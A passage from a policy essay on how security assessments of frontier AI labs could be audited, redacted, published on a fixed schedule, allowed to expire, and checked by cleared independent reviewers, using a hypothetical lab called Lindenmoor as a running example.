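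In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which companies would publish transparency reports "with appropriate redactions" and hire an independent auditor every year. It argued that transparency creates accountability and lets outsiders examine companies' decisions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the lab would write its own safety framework and report and then decide what to withhold, while the auditor would check only whether the lab had followed the framework. Khan wants companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator and wants someone else to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after OpenAI's proposal, includes both.

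Khan also suggests that with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of auditors. That is reasonable for testing defences against foreign spies, where the government's intelligence is hard to replace. But government assessments would also bring back the problem of officials summarising their own secrets.

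*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and the level of assurance, meaning how far the auditor relied on the company's own claims. The company could write the summary if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, that loose standards could let companies pick a lenient auditor, and that no auditor can easily rule out someone carrying the model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

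Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. He wanted them to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, so their access might not extend to the systems that protect the weights.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends a more gradual approach based on California's law, in which companies choose and disclose their precautions while the government develops the ability to check them. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules, and that disclosure produces the evidence for better ones. The weakness is that until anyone can check the precautions, the public has only the companies' descriptions of them.

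A narrower House bill, H.R. 3919, would have the NSA write a security guide for AI. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the final report would need a public version and could have a classified annex. The report would contain advice rather than test results, but Congress could use the same wording to require a public version of each lab assessment.

### When to publish, and when a statement expires

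Officials could reasonably wait for Lindenmoor to finish its repairs before publishing the finding, but the delay has to be the same for every lab. If they published clean results at once and delayed only the bad ones, readers would soon infer a bad result from any delay.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, which product is affected and when the deadline falls.

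If the Lindenmoor test ended on 30 April, officials could announce that week that they had finished and would publish the result on 29 July. By then Lindenmoor would have closed the contractor route, but the software flaw would still be open. Officials could publish the two successes in July, list "the state of repairs" among the omissions, and wait until the software's maker had fixed the flaw before disclosing that a weakness had remained. They would also need to set a final date for that disclosure.

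Lindenmoor also has to understand the finding to fix the weakness, and part of the explanation would be classified. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, has argued that labs need access to classified threat assessments. Without cleared staff, a lab might learn that testers got in but not why a foreign intelligence service would choose the same route.

The FRONTIER Act would be faster but tell the public less about repairs. A developer would have 14 days to explain what it was fixing, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. That judgement would go to the Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't require the developer to publish it.

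A clean result also goes out of date. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that some change, such as a new data centre or supplier, opens a secure lab to attack, and that a breachable lab never becomes secure. A reader who put the chance that the lab was breachable at 48% after the clean test should raise it to about 62% after six months and 72% after a year, which is higher than before the test. The 5% is invented, and a lab that kept improving would do better. But readers of an undated statement may assume that nothing has changed.

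*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to tell the government and the developer, but not the public, that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The public could go on relying on the old summary until the next report, up to six months later.

One argument for that silence is that announcing that Lindenmoor's clean result had suddenly lapsed would alert spies to a recent change. If every statement instead expired after six months, its expiry would reveal nothing about the lab. Officials could still withdraw a statement early when customers needed to act.

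### Who could check the summary

Someone checking a public summary of a classified assessment needs a clearance, enough technical skill to follow the attack, and freedom to disagree in public. Few people have all three. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed mandatory NSA reviews of powerful models, partly because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

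Federally funded research centres, private organisations that work mainly for the government, could fill some of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a proposal for the Defense Department to appoint qualified centres as outside assessors of the government's standards for evaluating frontier AI. Many of their staff have clearances, and RAND runs several of them. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at reporting findings that embarrass the agency that pays them.

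The pool of experts independent of the labs is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, but acknowledges that a long one might leave too few qualified people.

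An inspector general's office, with technical help from a research centre, is probably the best available checker. A president can dismiss the inspector general, so the intelligence committees should get the assessment and the summary at the same time.

The checker's statement could be short. For Lindenmoor, it might read: "I have read the classified assessment. The number of attempts and successes is correct. One omitted passage would make the result look worse." The last sentence would reveal no route or source, but it would tell readers whether the missing material makes the result look better or worse, which a list of omissions can't do. The statement should appear on the same day as the summary, unlike Robert Mueller's written objection, which took a month to reach the public.
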